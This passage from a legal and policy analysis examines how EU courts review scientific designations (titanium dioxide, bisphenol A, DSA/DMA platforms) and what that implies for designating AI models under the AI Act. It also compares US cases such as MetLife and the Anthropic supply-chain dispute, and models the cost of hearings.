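France and the Commission appealed and lost, though the Court of Justice agreed with part of their argument. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that the General Court exceeded its role by deciding for itself whether the committee's density value was appropriate, a question that required a scientific assessment. The annulment was still justified because the committee had not considered everything relevant.

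The Court of Justice said that the committee's opinion "contained nothing" from which the General Court could conclude that the committee had properly considered clumping when it chose the density of single particles (key passage quoted in Kila, *Titanium Dioxide*, 2025). It added that scientific uncertainty about clumping didn't excuse the omission.

Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta had read the same opinion differently, concluding that the committee knew about clumping and had chosen the standard density anyway. The committee hadn't clearly explained why, but in her view that didn't prove it had ignored the issue. The court evidently wanted a written explanation. Even a short one of why the density of single particles was suitable might have saved the classification, or at least forced the companies to prove that the choice was implausible.

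The calculation's importance also helped the companies. The Court of Justice accepted that an authority may give one piece of evidence more weight than the rest, but the density calculation was decisive for accepting the study, and the study was decisive for the classification. An omission in a minor calculation probably wouldn't have changed the outcome.

### Did the judges stay out of the science?

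The successful companies had a more specific complaint than PlasticsEurope. They identified one physical fact that the authority knew or should have considered, and showed how it might reverse a calculation on which the whole decision depended. PlasticsEurope mostly objected to how much weight ECHA had given to particular studies, and courts leave that kind of judgement to the authority.

The official explanation is that the judges in the successful cases reviewed only how the authority had reached its decision. In the coal-tar case, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that the General Court had dealt "exclusively" with a procedural question. Legal scholars have doubted that procedure and substance can be separated so neatly. Leonelli (2018) discussed this problem in connection with the coal-tar case in *The fine line between procedural and substantive review*.

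Antoine Bailleux says that in the titanium dioxide appeal, the Court of Justice relied on conceptual distinctions to avoid openly reviewing manifest errors. Judges can't say that the committee should have considered clumping without first deciding that clumping is relevant, which is partly a scientific judgement. Bailleux doesn't object to courts making such judgements, but proposes that they admit to it. They should annul a decision when it defies logic or departs from mainstream science, and leave genuine scientific controversies to the experts.

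Others think the courts go too far. Ćapeta wrote that judges "are not scientists and cannot become scientists", and would have let them annul the Commission's scientific choice only if it was "scientifically impossible" or if the committee hadn't objectively examined the relevant factors. In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, the campaign group foodwatch calls the final judgment contradictory and warns that it could invite more lawsuits from industry.

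Lawyers for industry have the opposite worry. Mayer Brown (2025) says that Ćapeta's approach would have drastically reduced judicial review, and welcomes the court's confirmation that complicated facts don't prevent it. Kila argues that hardly any company could prove that a scientific choice was impossible. Kila's law firm, Fieldfisher, has an interest, since two of its lawyers represented the companies in the coal-tar case. The objection is still a good one, because an authority could make a very poor choice that wasn't strictly impossible, and no court could correct it.

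Bailleux is probably right that the judges made a scientific judgement, although it was a fairly easy one. But when judges find only that an authority omitted a factor, the authority can still consider that factor properly and may reach the same conclusion again. It would not have had that option if the judges had chosen the correct density themselves.

AI evaluation has fewer settled methods than toxicology, so Bailleux's approach would leave the Commission a lot of freedom. Experts disagree, for example, about how many attempts a model should get at a task and how much help it should get from software tools. But some errors are clear even without settled methods, such as a score inflated by a leaked answer key.

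### How much evidence does precaution require?

The precautionary principle lets an authority act before it knows for certain that a risk is real or how serious it is. In the words of the bisphenol A judgment, the authority doesn't have to wait until the seriousness of the risk becomes "fully apparent". It may impose restrictions when studies are inconclusive but real harm remains likely if the risk materialises.

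EU courts don't accept a purely hypothetical risk as grounds for a decision. The authority needs a scientific assessment of the evidence available at the time. According to *MRF 2023.196* (2023), a Danish legal commentary from the University of Copenhagen, the authority should also normally decide what level of risk is unacceptable before it assesses the risk, though REACH's special procedure modifies this rule. The commentary refers readers to an article by Pagh on what the earlier *Pfizer* judgment (T-13/99) means for the precautionary principle.

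A pesticide case gives a better idea of how little evidence can be enough. In May 2013 the Commission restricted three insecticides to protect bees, after the EU tightened the conditions for approving them. Bayer challenged the restrictions, and the General Court of the European Union ruled on the challenge in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018). Bayer then appealed (C-499/18 P).

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had to finish its risk assessment by the end of 2012, before new guidance on testing was ready. If the Commission had waited for it, the assessment would have been more accurate. The General Court accepted that, because of the deadline, EFSA might be unable to rule out some risks that didn't exist. The Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless found no legal error, because nobody can demand an exhaustive assessment when the science is uncertain. The Commission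 also didn't have to wait for ongoing studies. EFSA had about eight months, which the General Court considered "neither excessively short nor unusual", according to a press release from the Court of Justice.

To restrict the insecticides, the Commission needed "solid and convincing evidence" that could "reasonably raise doubts" about whether they still met the conditions for approval, but it didn't have to resolve the uncertainty. EFSA could also rely on its own scientific opinion, which identified weaknesses in the existing testing guidelines. The AI Office would like the same freedom when a standard benchmark is out of date, though the court based this part of its reasoning on the specific rules for reviewing pesticides.

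### Does the principle apply to AI designations?

The articles of the AI Act don't mention the precautionary principle, whereas REACH and the pesticide rules expressly rely on it. The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice mentions it, but the code is voluntary and concerns how providers assess their own models. The EU treaties refer to the principle only in connection with the environment.

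EU courts treat precaution as a general principle of law that protects health and safety as well as the environment. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to public health, safety and security. If the Commission can take precautions against a chemical that might poison fish, it should also be able to take them against a model that might help someone spread a virus. Precaution has less support in case law when the feared harm is to fundamental rights or to "society as a whole", and the Commission would be making a new argument if it relied on precaution in those cases.

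Even where the principle applies, the Commission couldn't use it to avoid proving equivalence. Pesticides need approval and must meet safety conditions to keep it, so a reasonable doubt about whether they meet those conditions can justify a restriction. A model below the computation threshold needs no approval under the Act, and the Commission bears the burden of proving equivalence, so a reasonable doubt about whether the model is behind the leading ones isn't enough.

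PlasticsEurope made a similar argument about bisphenol A. It said an authority can rely on precaution when it doesn't know how much risk a substance poses, but still needs evidence that the substance has a dangerous property. The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't need to settle the general question. It upheld ECHA's caution about whether anyone could determine a safe level of exposure, and denied that the General Court had allowed ECHA to base its decision on unreliable data.

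The same division would work well for AI, and the Commission could rely on precaution only when assessing possible harm. For ESM3, it would first need ordinary evidence that the model was general-purpose and equivalent to the most advanced models. It could then accept some uncertainty about whether an attacker would succeed.

### A designation based on one benchmark

In an invented example of how the case law might apply, a chatbot model below the computation threshold gets 264 of 300 science questions right (88%), and the best model gets 270 right (90%). The Commission had decided beforehand to accept a gap of up to five percentage points, so it designates the model.

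At the hearing, the provider pointed out that 90 of the questions had been on a public website before it trained the model. A spreadsheet in the Commission's file supports the provider's complaint. The model got 89 of those 90 questions right, but only 175 of the other 210 (83%). The best model scored 90% on both groups, so the provider's model trailed it by nearly seven points on the questions that hadn't leaked.

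If the decision didn't mention the leak, the provider would very probably win. The case would be close to the coal-tar pitch case, because the Commission had a figure in its file that could reverse its main calculation and didn't address it. The judges could rule for the provider without deciding that 83% was the right score.

The provider's case would be harder if the Commission had discussed the leak. It might have said, for instance, that it kept the leaked questions because the best model had probably seen them too. The provider would then have to show that this explanation was implausible, and it would have a good argument, since the best model did no better on the leaked questions than on the others.

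The designation would be risky even without a leak. The titanium dioxide judgment allows an authority to give one piece of evidence decisive weight, but the committee in that case had weighed it with other evidence. A test of 300 science questions provides little evidence about coding, autonomy or tool use, and the Commission must consider all seven criteria in Annex XIII.

### A designation based on several tests with known errors

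In a second invented case, the Commission runs four tests on another model and reports their weaknesses:

| Test | Designated model | Best model | Weakness the Commission reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 coding tasks | 71% | 74% | Margin of error of about 4 points on the gap |
| 1,000 science questions | 84% | 87% | Margin of error of about 3 points on the gap |
| 100 long tasks on a computer | 38% | 52% | Margin of error of about 14 points on the gap |
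| 200 computer security exercises | 60% | 63% | An AI system marked the answers, and got 6 wrong out of 100 that staff checked |

The Commission had set a limit of eight points for the gap on each of the two large tests. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, the gap is only seven points for coding and six for science, so the Commission bases its decision mainly on these tests. It uses the security exercises only as support. It acknowledges that the results on the long tasks count against equivalence, but gives them less weight because there were only 100 tasks. It also discusses the other Annex XIII criteria.

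The provider objects that customers care most about long tasks and that the AI marker is unreliable. Both points are reasonable, but the Commission would probably win. It has relied on its strongest evidence and given the weakest a smaller role, much as ECHA did with the studies of bisphenol A. The provider is asking the judges to weigh the tests differently, which they generally won't do.

The result could change if the Commission relied mainly on the security exercises. A marker that misgrades 6% of answers could shift a model's score by up to six points, twice the gap between the two models. The Commission would have disclosed the error but not dealt with its effect on the conclusion.

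The provider could also win if it had given the Commission a reliable study of 1,000 long tasks that found a gap of 15 points, and the Commission had ignored it. The small sample would then no longer be a good reason to give long tasks less weight. The judges would have to decide whether the finding of equivalence was still plausible given the study. That would depend on how much the Commission's definition of equivalence relied on a model's ability to work autonomously.

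### A designation based only on user numbers

The last invented model helps companies answer their customers' emails. It has 40,000 registered business users in the EU and scores 55% on a broad test where the leading models score about 90%. The Commission relies on the Annex XIII presumption for models with at least 10,000 registered business users, and designates the model without discussing any other criterion.

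This would probably be the weakest of the three decisions, even though the user count is accurate. The parties would first dispute whether impact alone is enough for designation under the Act when a model clearly lacks high-impact capabilities. That is a question of law, so judges would decide it themselves, without the deference that the manifest error test gives the Commission.

Even if the Commission won that argument, it would still have failed to consider the other criteria. The presumption about business users covers only part of one criterion, even for a model that exceeds the threshold by a factor of four. The Commission could therefore lose as it did in the coal-tar pitch case, where it had applied a formula exactly as written.

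Precaution wouldn't fill this gap, because a user count shows how far a problem could spread but not that one exists. The Commission would need to compare the model's reach with that of the leading models and find out what its customers use it for. It would have a much better case if thousands of banks and hospitals let the model answer urgent messages without human checks, since one recurring error could then do serious harm. But 40,000 users wouldn't be very alarming if most customers use it to draft polite replies that an employee then reads.

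## What legal challenges have cost in time and in designations

By early December 2026, the EU courts had ruled on challenges to eight designations under the DSA and the DMA, the EU's two main laws on large platforms. They annulled one, the designation of Meta's Marketplace, which the Commission had withdrawn more than a year earlier. The rulings came between two and three years after the designations, except in one fast-tracked case, and the companies had to comply while they waited.

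These cases are an imperfect guide to AI models because the Commission based the designations on user numbers and financial thresholds rather than a judgement of capability.

### The record since 2023

The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated on 6 November, includes 29 services designated under the DSA, 28 of which remain designated. Seven of the 29 designations have led to lawsuits, according to Peers. The first round of DMA designations, in September 2023, covered 22 services, according to Silicon UK's *TikTok Parent Loses Bid To Avoid EU ‘Gatekeeper’ Label*. Companies challenged five of those designations.

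| | DSA | DMA, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Services designated | 29 | 22 |
| Designations challenged | 7 | 5 |
| Challenge failed in the General Court | 3 | 4 |
| Designation annulled | 0 | 1 |
| No ruling known | 4 | 0 |

The next table shows the time from designation to the General Court's judgment, rounded to whole months. Companies usually sue about ten weeks after designation, so the court cases were somewhat shorter than these figures.

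| Service | Designated | Judgment | Months | Result and current position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok (DMA) | September 2023 | July 2024 | 10 | ByteDance lost; appeal pending |
| Zalando (DSA) | April 2023 | September 2025 | 28 | Zalando lost; appeal pending |
| Amazon's store (DSA) | April 2023 | November 2025 | 31 | Amazon lost; both sides have appealed |
| Messenger and Marketplace (DMA) | September 2023 | June 2026 | 33 | Meta lost on Messenger and won on Marketplace |
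| App Store and iOS (DMA) | September 2023 | July 2026 | 34 | Apple lost |
| Stripchat (DSA) | December 2023 | October 2026 | 34 | The operator lost; it can still appeal until mid or late December |
| Pornhub and XVideos (DSA) | December 2023 | None yet | 35 so far | Pending in October 2026 |
| XNXX (DSA) | July 2024 | None yet | 29 so far | Pending in October 2026 |
| Google Shopping (DSA) | April 2023 | None known | – | Peers lists a challenge but gives no outcome |

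Eight rulings are too few to estimate how often the courts annul designations. If the true rate were 30%, the chance of at most one annulment in eight would still be about one in four. The eight also aren't fully independent, because one case covered both of Meta's services and another covered both of Apple's.

ByteDance sued on 16 November 2023, and Digital Policy Alert's *General Court dismissed Apple’s challenges to gatekeeper designation* gives the same date for Apple. The General Court ruled on ByteDance's case after eight months and on Apple's after almost 32. The main difference is that ByteDance asked for the expedited procedure, which the court granted within about three weeks. Apple's dispute was also larger, since the court joined three of its cases.

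Much of the wait in the ordinary procedure comes after the hearing. In the General Court of the European Union's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the judgment came exactly a year after the hearing on 3 June 2025. Stripchat's operator sued on 29 February 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Technius v Commission* (2024), and waited about 11 months for judgment after its hearing. ByteDance, by contrast, waited 79 days after its hearing.

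An appeal can take longer than an expedited first case. ByteDance appealed on 26 September 2024, according to Agence Europe's *TikTok goes to Court of Justice of EU*. More than 26 months later, the Court of Justice has held a hearing and an advocate general has given an opinion on part of the case, but there is no judgment. This is the first challenge to a DMA designation that the court has heard, according to Foo's *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*. Later appeals might be quicker once the court has settled the basic questions.

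### Late rulings and immediate duties

AI developers release new models much faster than the EU courts decide cases. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. A developer that releases a new model every three months would release nine to eleven more in the 28 to 34 months between designation and an ordinary judgment, and about three more before an expedited judgment.

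A company whose model is below the computation threshold may take longer to release new models, but the judgment would still often come after most users had moved to another model. The judgment would then matter mainly for fines, damages and how the Commission treats later models.

A designated company has to comply while it waits for a judgment. Zalando and Amazon had to follow the DSA's strictest rules from August 2023, more than two years before they lost their cases, although a judge temporarily suspended one of Amazon's duties. Meta had to comply with the DMA for Marketplace from March 2024 until April 2025, and the court did not find the designation unlawful until June 2026.

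The Commission called the impact of that judgment "limited" because the designation had already ended, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026). The impact was limited for the Commission, but the court's delay hurt Meta more than the Commission, because Meta had spent more than 13 months under duties that rested on an unlawful decision.

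The Commission's list gives little sign that it was reluctant to enforce the rules against companies that were suing it. By November 2026 the Commission had opened formal proceedings over four of the seven services whose designations companies had challenged, compared with nine of the other 22. In March 2026 it issued preliminary findings against Pornhub and XNXX while their lawsuits were pending.

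A weakness of this comparison is that the four services are all adult sites, which the Commission would probably have pursued anyway to protect children. Amazon and Zalando have received only requests for information, but so have several services that never sued, such as Pinterest and the App Store.

The Commission has fined only X, Temu and AliExpress, and nobody challenged their designations. This is weak evidence that challenges affect who gets fined, because if the Commission had picked three of the 29 services at random, there would be a 42% chance that none of them had been challenged.

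These fines also show that enforcement can be slow even when no one challenges the designation in court. The Commission fined Temu almost exactly two years after designating it, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing such proceedings.

Platform cases can't show whether keeping duties in force during a lawsuit is enough for an AI model. Most platform duties, such as publishing a database of advertisements, are still useful if a company starts late, but testing an AI model is much less useful once its weights are public.

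### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, about 3.5 times the threshold of 45 million. The figure covers the six months to March, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

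OpenAI has four months to comply. Four months from the end of August is the end of December, but Euronews gives the deadline as the end of November. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts compliance in January 2027.

OpenAI had until 10 November to sue if it received the decision on the day the Commission adopted it. No lawsuit is publicly known as of early December, but that isn't strong evidence that OpenAI accepted the designation. Peers' list of cases dates from 18 October, before the deadline, and the courts publish new cases with a delay. The notice of Stripchat's lawsuit is dated about two and a half months after the operator sued. With a similar delay, the notice of a lawsuit filed on 10 November would be dated late January.

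OpenAI would have trouble disputing the number of users. It supplied the figure itself, and about 72% of those users would have to be miscounted for the true number to fall below the 45 million threshold. Amazon was in a similar position, so it challenged the law instead of the count.

A count is harder to defend when it is close to the threshold or when people disagree about whom to include. Roblox reported 46.6 million users, so a downward correction of 3.5% would take it below the 45 million threshold. Zalando put its website's users at about 30 million, while the Commission put them at about 83 million. Kroet reported in *Online retailer Zalando bound by strictest EU platform rules* that Zalando still complained about the lack of a common counting method after losing its challenge.

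Zalando's dispute concerned one number and one fixed threshold, so once the court had decided whom to count, it could determine whether the threshold was met. In a dispute over an AI model's capabilities, the parties can disagree about which test to use, how many attempts to allow, which models to compare and how close the results must be to count as equivalent. Each of these questions can change the outcome, and settling one leaves the others open.

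It was harder to decide what kind of service ChatGPT is than whether it had enough users. OpenAI reported 120 million users in October 2025, far above the threshold. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported that the Commission said it was "assessing" the information. The Commission made the designation about ten months later. It may have had other reasons to hesitate, including the politics of regulating a prominent American company, but a user count that nobody seriously disputed did not lead to a quick decision while the classification was unresolved.

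The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), OpenAI's own DSA reports had treated it as a search engine since 2024. That would make it awkward for the company to argue otherwise in court.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites Politico's reporting that most conversations fall outside it. If a user asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, the DSA should apply, but it may not if the user then discusses whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. OpenAI may dispute this wider reading later if the Commission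 relies on it to demand something from the company.

The Commission designated an OpenAI consumer service because many people use it to search, so it didn't have to show what OpenAI's models can do. The case doesn't test how the Commission would prove that a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. But the Commission could face an argument over whether a model is "general-purpose" that resembles the one over "search engine".

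### Designations that never happened

Companies have avoided more DMA designations by persuading the Commission than by persuading judges. On 5 September 2023 the Commission opened investigations into Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services: the search engine Bing, the browser Edge and Microsoft Advertising. All four services met the numerical thresholds, but the companies argued that none was an important gateway. On 12 February 2024, after 160 days, the Commission decided not to designate any of them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026) gives these dates for iMessage.

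The Commission had already designated Bing under the DSA, where it has 119 million reported users. Designation under the DSA depends only on how many people use a search engine, but under the DMA Microsoft was able to argue successfully that the number was misleading.

Four services escaped designation at the hearing stage in five months, while the courts have annulled one designation in three years. Sparing those four services doesn't necessarily show that legal rights weaken regulators, because the number of designations is a poor measure of success. If Bing and Edge really aren't important gateways, the Commission avoided at least two mistakes, and perhaps four, and saved itself the work of supervising services that don't matter much. The General Court has since upheld the decision on Edge, but it never ruled on whether the Commission was right to spare iMessage.

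The four investigations show that delay has the most effect before designation. The DMA's duties didn't apply to iMessage while the Commission was investigating it, whereas a lawsuit after designation doesn't delay the duties. A long investigation would usually also delay the duties for an AI model below the computation threshold, and the AI Act has no equivalent of the DMA's five-month target for such investigations.

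Courthouse News' *TikTok tells Europe’s top court it isn’t Big Tech royalty* explains that the DMA's drafters chose numerical presumptions partly because competition cases had taken so long. The Commission opened its Google Shopping case in 2010 and fined the company in 2017, and the Court of Justice gave the final judgment in 2024. Under the DMA, the Commission designated TikTok 64 days after ByteDance's notification.

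The DMA achieved this speed partly by requiring less evidence from the Commission. Schrepel and Godefroy de Boiscuillé have argued that it produces the same results as competition law "at a lower evidentiary cost". The Commission gets no such reduction when it designates an AI model on qualitative grounds. The closer comparison under the DMA is the designation of iPadOS, which took the Commission almost eight months.

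We also can't tell from the EU record which designations the Commission never attempted for fear of losing. A regulator that designates only obvious cases will win nearly all its lawsuits. The most serious argument that legal challenges weaken regulators is that they deter designations in this way, and the best-known American example seems at first to support it.

### MetLife and the end of a designation programme

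After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The council can designate a non-bank financial company whose distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company under stricter rules. Like the EU when it designates an AI model, the council has to act on a risk that may never materialise.

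The council designated four such companies: the insurers AIG and Prudential and the lender GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued in January 2015. Rosemary Collyer, a federal judge in Washington, cancelled MetLife's designation on 30 March 2016, a little over 15 months after the council made it.

Collyer found two main faults. The council had said in its 2012 guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and examined only the consequences, without admitting the change. It had also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The first fault is a warning for the Commission if it wants to depart from its own guidelines for a model like ESM3.

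By October 2018, none of the four companies was still designated. It is tempting to conclude that one lawsuit destroyed the programme, but the other three designations ended in different ways:

| Company | Designation ended | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|
| MetLife | March 2016 | The judge cancelled it |
| GE Capital | June 2016 | The council withdrew it after the company had sold most of its business |
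| AIG | September 2017 | The council withdrew it under the Trump administration |
| Prudential | October 2018 | The council withdrew it under the Trump administration |

In April 2015, almost a year before the MetLife judgment, GE announced that it would sell most of GE Capital, so the judgment can't have caused that decision. GE Capital's exit from designation was arguably a success for the council, because the company had become smaller and less risky.

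The change of government was probably the main reason the other two designations, of AIG and Prudential, ended. Collyer's judgment had no direct effect on them, and the council had appealed. An appeals court heard the case in October 2016, less than three weeks before the presidential election, but never ruled on it. The new administration was sceptical of the designations and ordered a review of the process in April 2017. The government dropped the appeal in January 2018. A different administration might have continued the appeal and won, or designated MetLife again with better reasons.

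The judgment may still have made the withdrawals easier, since officials could say that a court had found the council's methods inadequate. There is no good way to measure that influence separately.

In December 2019, the council adopted new guidance that made designation a last resort. Before designating a company, it would have to estimate how likely the company was to fall into distress and assess whether the benefits of designation justified the costs. These requirements closely resembled the points on which the council had lost in court, but the council adopted them by choice, since a judge deciding one case had no power to rewrite its general policy.

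The council dropped both requirements in November 2023, under the Biden administration, but hadn't designated another company of this kind by the time that administration ended in January 2025. The 2019 guidance therefore can't fully explain the lack of new designations. The council may have feared another lawsuit, lacked the political will or seen no company that justified the effort.

MetLife shows that a company can defeat a designation based on a plausible but poorly explained prediction. One decision by one judge isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen to AI models, and American judges approach costs differently from EU judges. The Commission is also less likely to change direction suddenly than a council whose leading members change with the president, though a new college of commissioners could still lose interest in designations.

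### Do lawsuits slow American regulators down?

Legal scholars in the US have argued for decades about whether the threat of lawsuits causes "ossification", in which agencies spend years preparing for possible objections or give up on making rules.

In *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined 58 significant safety standards that the workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Officials and outside experts blamed the delays on demanding judicial review, additional procedural requirements and changing priorities.

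The study doesn't show how many of those years were due to the courts. The auditors asked people what caused the delays, and officials have some incentive to blame judges when a standard is late. OSHA also faces a stricter legal test than most American agencies.

In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee looked for ossification in a larger set of rules, those of the US Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990. Judicial review became much more demanding over that period, but the evidence of ossification was fairly weak. The department kept issuing many rules and usually finished them reasonably quickly.

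Richard Pierce objected in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most rules are too minor for anyone to want to fight over. A department could issue hundreds of routine rules on time while its few important ones took a decade. The objection is strong and fits the OSHA figures. Both studies may be right about the rules they examined.

In *To the Chevron Station* (1990), Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott tracked what happened after US federal courts sent cases back to agencies. In about 40% of the cases, the challenger eventually obtained a major change. In most of the others, the agency ended up close to its original policy after spending time and effort on the lawsuit.

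Legal challenges may also discourage regulators from using powers that are hard to defend in court. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that court defeats in the 1970s helped push the American car safety agency away from writing new standards and towards recalls, which were easier to defend. Recalls fix defects in existing cars but do less to improve the design of new ones. If the Commission lost a court case over its first qualitative designation, it could similarly decide to regulate only the models above the computation threshold.

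A qualitative designation of a commercially important model would probably resemble OSHA's contested standards more than an ordinary Interior Department rule, since the provider would have the motive and the money to fight it. But a designation involves only one provider and one model, while a rule applies to a whole industry and American agencies normally have to invite and respond to public comments. Seven years would therefore be a poor estimate for a designation, and these studies don't provide a better one.

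The general claim that legal challenges weaken regulators is hard to accept. Review seems to have little effect on routine decisions, but it may have a large effect on a few expensive and controversial ones. For AI models, that would mean the Commission is more cautious when the evidence is uncertain and the stakes are high. That caution is useful if it leads the Commission to run a better test, but harmful if officials spend an extra year polishing a decision that was already sound.

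### When the designation itself is the danger

The arguments so far are based on the assumption that regulators make designations in good faith. In 2026, the Pentagon used a different power against the AI company Anthropic, and the company's lawsuits show why an affected business may need a court quickly.

Anthropic didn't want the US military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Congress had created such powers mainly to keep hostile actors from sabotaging military systems. Hegseth also said that military contractors could no longer do business with the company.

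Anthropic sued on 9 March, in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which would violate the right to free speech. She also found that the government had probably denied Anthropic due process by giving it no proper notice or chance to respond.

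But the other court, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology during an armed conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

Both decisions were provisional. Lin had to decide only whether Anthropic was likely to win, and the Washington judges only whether the designation should stay in force during the case. Still, the first ruling came 17 days after Anthropic sued, while ByteDance waited 81 days for a decision on its request to suspend its DMA duties. A company that loses customers because of a designation may not be able to wait that long.

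The case is good evidence that a government can use a technical-sounding designation power against a company it is quarrelling with. Officials who know that a judge may soon ask for their evidence have a reason not to designate a company out of anger. Counting delays and lost designations misses this benefit of judicial review, because nobody can count the designations officials decided against.

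It is weaker evidence about the AI Act, because an EU designation requires a provider to test and secure its model but doesn't forbid anyone to buy it. The Commission must also compare the model with the most advanced ones, which leaves less room for a personal grudge than a broad appeal to national security does. But the Commission can largely choose which model to examine first. If it singled out a developer that had just criticised EU policy, the developer would do better to argue unequal treatment than to prove a hidden motive.

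## Ways to decide quickly and still hear the provider

A lawsuit doesn't suspend a designation, so most of the delay that leaves a risky model unregulated comes before the decision. The Commission or the legislators could shorten that stage, or make a hasty decision easier to correct:

| Option | Main gain | Main risk in court | Possible under present law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fixed hearing | The provider knows when the decision will come | The time is too short for the evidence | Yes, as a voluntary timetable |
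| Designation first, hearing afterwards | The duties start weeks earlier | The case wasn't urgent enough | Probably, if Article 94 covers designations |
| Designation that expires | A mistake ends by itself | Renewal without fresh evidence | Yes, but only with full proof |
| More numerical presumptions | The provider has to rebut a number | The Commission exceeded its delegated powers | Partly |
| Published test protocols | Fewer disputes about method | Officials apply the protocol mechanically | Yes |

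### What a month of hearing costs

How long it is worth waiting for a hearing depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes. In an example with invented figures, a model has a 30% chance of posing a systemic risk. If it does, each month without a designation causes society 10 units of harm. If the model is safe, each month of designation causes 1 unit of harm, and the mistake takes eight months to correct, about as long as ByteDance's fast-tracked court case took.

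If the Commission designates the model at once, its only possible mistake is to designate a safe one, with an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 × 8 = 5.6 units. If it first holds a hearing lasting *d* months, a risky model stays unregulated during that time, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 × *d* = 3*d*. The two losses are equal when *d* = 5.6 / 3, or about 1.9 months (57 days), so a hearing is worth holding only if it is shorter than that.

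This assumes that the hearing removes all error, which no real hearing does. Suppose that after the hearing the Commission still designates a share *a* of the safe models and wrongly spares a share *b* of the risky ones, and that both mistakes take eight months to correct. Hearing the provider first then costs

3*d* + 5.6*a* + 24*b*

where 24 is 0.3 × 10 × 8. The longest worthwhile hearing becomes much shorter:

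| Errors left after the hearing | Longest worthwhile hearing |
|---|---|
| None | 57 days |
| Half of the safe models still designated | 28 days |
| One in 10 risky models wrongly spared | 32 days |
| Both of these | 4 days |

The choice between deciding at once and hearing the provider first depends most on how many models would be wrongly spared. If providers could persuade the Commission to drop more than about 23% of correct designations (5.6 / 24), deciding at once would be better even if the hearing took no time.

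A longer hearing is easier to justify if only a court can correct a wrong designation, because an ordinary court case takes about 30 months, not eight. Deciding at once would then cause a loss of 0.7 × 1 × 30 = 21 units, and an error-free hearing would be worthwhile if it took up to seven months.

The example also leaves out the risk that a court annuls a designation because the provider had no hearing. If courts annulled half of such designations, and each annulment left a risky model unregulated for two months, this would add 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 × 2 = 3 units to the expected loss from deciding at once. The break-even point would rise from 1.9 to about 2.9 months.

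Some dangers don't fit the example's assumption of steady monthly harm. If the provider publishes the model's weights on the tenth day of the hearing, designating the model afterwards doesn't stop the harm. Estimating a 30% chance of risk also doesn't relieve the Commission of its burden of proof. The example applies best when the Commission can already show that a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones but doesn't know how much harm the model would do.

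### The UK's nine-month limit

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recently had to make similarly complicated judgements by a fixed date. It can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity, such as search, and then regulate how the company behaves there. Before designating a company, the CMA must find that it has substantial and entrenched market power, looking at least five years ahead, and a position of strategic significance. The company's turnover must also exceed a threshold.

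Section 14 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* gives the CMA nine months to decide whether to designate a company, starting from the day it notifies the company. If the CMA misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided not to designate. Before deciding, the CMA must hold a public consultation on its proposed decision.

The CMA's case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, gives the timetable for the first case. The CMA opened its investigation on 14 January 2025, published a proposed decision on 24 June and took comments until 22 July. Google could also put its case orally to the decision-makers. The CMA designated Google on 10 October, three days before the deadline.

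The CMA opened its investigations of Apple's and Google's mobile platforms on 23 January 2025. In July it proposed to designate both (CMA, 2025), and it did so on 22 October, the last day allowed.

The deadline seems to have worked, though the CMA used nearly all of its time. The stage from proposal to final decision took 108 days for search and 91 for mobile, much longer than the 57 days in the invented example. Some of that time went on public consultation. According to the CMA, more than 80 stakeholders gave feedback on the search proposal. The Commission has to hear only the provider before designating an AI model, so it should be able to finish this stage sooner.

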